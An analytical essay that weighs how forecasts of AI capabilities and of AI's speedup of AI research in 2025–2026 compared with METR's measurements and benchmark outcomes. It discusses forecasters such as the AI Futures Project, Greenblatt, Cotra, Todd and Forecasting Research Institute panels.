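The most striking low forecast came from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in mid-August 2026, gave each researcher's forecast from the group's model. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's, which expected the fastest progress, implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues derived a speedup of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR found that the pace of progress had doubled and attributed about 80% of that doubling to AI.

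Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

It is uncertain how badly these forecasts missed, because the outcome is itself uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range. If the overall speedup was 2 and AI's share matched Tadepalli's lower estimate, the contribution would be about 1.4, slightly above the range. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic mostly gained from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, the forecasts may not have been too low.

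Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already indicated a speedup of at least 1.5. But that card came out in late September, too late to inform the August forecasts.

If METR is right, the AI Futures Project had previously revised its expectations in the wrong direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, moved the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected smaller speedups before full automation. Within four months, the group had moved the date closer. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median fell from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also shortened its estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, compared with METR's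 November figure of 3.6.

### Predictions that were too high

Before METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, Becker and colleagues collected predictions from the programmers and from outside experts in economics and machine learning. All three groups expected AI to save a lot of time:

| Who made the prediction | Predicted change in time per task | Predicted task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers | 24% less | 1.32 |
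| Machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Economists | 39% less | 1.64 |
| *Measured result* | *19% more* | *0.84* |

The experts predicted roughly twice the task speedup that Becker and colleagues measured. They knew the study's design, which software projects were involved and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. They also had a reason to be careful, because the researchers offered up to $50 for an accurate answer and reduced the payment by the square of the error. The economists' prediction would have earned about $18.

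These predictions were about tools that already existed, so the feedback loop did not cause the errors. People overestimated how useful the tools were for this work. The programmers, who knew their own projects best, made the smallest error, but even they predicted a speedup when the tools actually slowed them down.

Greenblatt's expectations for 2025 were also too high. In Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he recalls thinking there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought time horizons to eight hours by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. This was well short of the progress he had considered plausible, though not necessarily most likely.

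The forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high for most of its first year and a half. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario overestimated AI's contribution to research by much more. In early 2026, they estimated that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

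By November, Lifland and colleagues were writing that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's forecast of the speedup would have seemed far too high in February, but too low nine months later, judged by METR's figure. Some of that reversal reflects real progress, but some must come from changes in how people estimate the speedup.

### Forecasts of what models can do

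Cotra's forecast of time horizons has had a similar reversal. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, so the tests were becoming too easy to measure it well. Cotra now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

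METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. But METR measured it on new, harder tasks and tested only public models. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length, the old tasks would have given a longer horizon. Cotra's first forecast may therefore have been about right or much too low, and there is no longer a good way to tell which.

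Forecasts of other capabilities were more consistently too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with various groups' expectations. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

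Many of these forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a forecast that progress overtook almost at once. The table combines it with three of Todd's comparisons:

| What people predicted for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
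|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (median expert) | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

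The 33% programming result was only five problems out of 15, so it is less dramatic than it looks. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Some newer forecasts already look too low. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Starting from three hours in April 2026, the length of task AI can complete at that success rate would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months, as it did before 2024.

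A forecast can underestimate capabilities without underestimating the speedup, though, because models can improve much faster on tests than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons people extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes on its researchers' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

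Extrapolations of METR's data predict performance on tasks like METR's, so they could be accurate despite this gap. The comparison is strongest as evidence against predictions about research that are drawn directly from benchmark results. Greenblatt thinks the gap is much smaller. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap isn't growing quickly.

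But Greenblatt also reports that one of his own forecasts was too low. On software tasks that a computer can easily check, he had expected time horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thinks they are around 20 times as long. So whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on which tasks we use to score it.

### A threefold acceleration by 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

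The question measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

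The respondents also estimated how likely progress would be to become three times as fast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Many of the experts evidently thought that AI could do such projects without speeding up progress that much. They thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

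METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle the question. It covers one company, uses a different measure and found a doubling. The baseline also differs, because progress across the industry had already sped up after 2024. Doubling the recent pace would therefore more than double the pace from 2018 to 2024. The two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027 to end in time, but very fast growth later could offset slow growth at first.

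The medians are a weak guide to what forecasters in general believed, because there were only 18 respondents and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude on other questions. If the acceleration happens, that would not prove that 20% was too low, because things with a 20% chance happen fairly often. We would need many such forecasts to judge whether they were too low.

### Whether forecasters neglected the feedback loop

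Forecasts could have been too low because forecasters extended past trends and left out AI's growing contribution to research. The AI Futures Project's model includes this feedback loop, so if METR is right, the group must have misjudged how strong the loop was or when it would start to matter.

The August forecast illustrates the possible mistake. In its simplest form, the method subtracts 1 from the coding speedup and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals, so a speedup of 2 would become 3 after one doubling and 5 after two. Kokotajlo estimated an August speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested faster growth, with the reported speedup rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those reports mean the remainder doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after adjusting for the unusually large step to Mythos. Kokotajlo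 chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to other researchers.

Kwa's weights give a rough idea of how much each choice mattered. With coding as half of research labour and a weight of 0.55 for labour as a whole, three months of growth would have had these results:

| Coding speedup in August | Doubling time | Coding speedup in November | Speedup of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 2.5 | 1.29 |
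| 2 | 2 months | 3.8 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 5 months | 5.5 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 6.4 | 1.67 |

Starting from 2, even the fastest growth doesn't bring research close to 1.7 times its old speed. Starting from 4, the figure staff had reported in the spring, moderate growth nearly does. The group's full model is more complicated, and the last column leaves out training compute; including it would make the effect on overall progress smaller. But three months is too short for feedback to compound much, so most of the error was probably in the estimate of how much AI was already helping in August. Alternatively, METR's estimate could be too high.

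METR's two trials gave Kokotajlo good reason to doubt the staff's figure of 4. A value of 2 was a compromise between that figure and the second trial's results. The trials may have led forecasters to discount self-reports too much.

Lifland and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that AI began to help earlier than they had thought. They took their model's simulations that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November, then kept only those that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May. This second condition made their forecasts later, because most of the simulations that matched November alone had a lower speedup in May, so AI's contribution had grown faster in them.

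Lifland and colleagues consider both wrong parameter values and mistakes in the model's structure as explanations for their error. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion, but they infer that recent points on the Epoch Capabilities Index must each have added more to research productivity than earlier points did. If so, a model fitted to the modest gains of 2025 would underestimate those of 2026 even if it included the feedback loop.

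Neglecting feedback explains even less of the error in the benchmark forecasts. Todd admits giving too little weight to further acceleration, but emphasizes two other mistakes more. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model scoring near zero can be closer to a good score than it seems. A forecaster could have avoided both mistakes without any view on whether AI speeds up AI research.

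### A small and uneven record

The low forecasts of the speedup are not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Greenblatt's and the AI Futures Project's both count as misses because of the same METR assessment, so an error there would affect both. Kokotajlo's estimate of the coding speedup also drew partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt, which put the labour uplift at 1.7. There are more benchmark forecasts, but they mostly cover the same 18 months, and one unexpected improvement in training methods could have made many of them too low at once.

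People also write more about surprising errors than about forecasts that were roughly right. A forecaster who had predicted a speedup of 1.7 would have had less reason to publish a post about it in November. Todd's formal forecasts partly correct for this because they count the successes too. Three of the five outcomes fell within Todd's range, and in the other two, progress was faster than Todd expected. This is consistent with a tendency to forecast too low, but two misses by one person are very weak evidence.

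### The forecasts made since November

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. An AI company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

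Most of the forecasting methods don't depend on the feedback loop. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a date between July and September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks gives late 2027, and extending the labour uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. The full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when matched to November's speedup alone, and a later date when also matched to May's.

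In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says people are revising their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to see extra computing power for experiments as a likely cause of the acceleration. METR's evidence also covers only the automation of AI research. It is no reason to expect that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else, because that may require data from fields where results are slow or hard to judge.

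In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move these dates a long way. For example, the AI Futures Project moved its expected date for full coding automation years later in December 2025, then more than a year earlier in April 2026.
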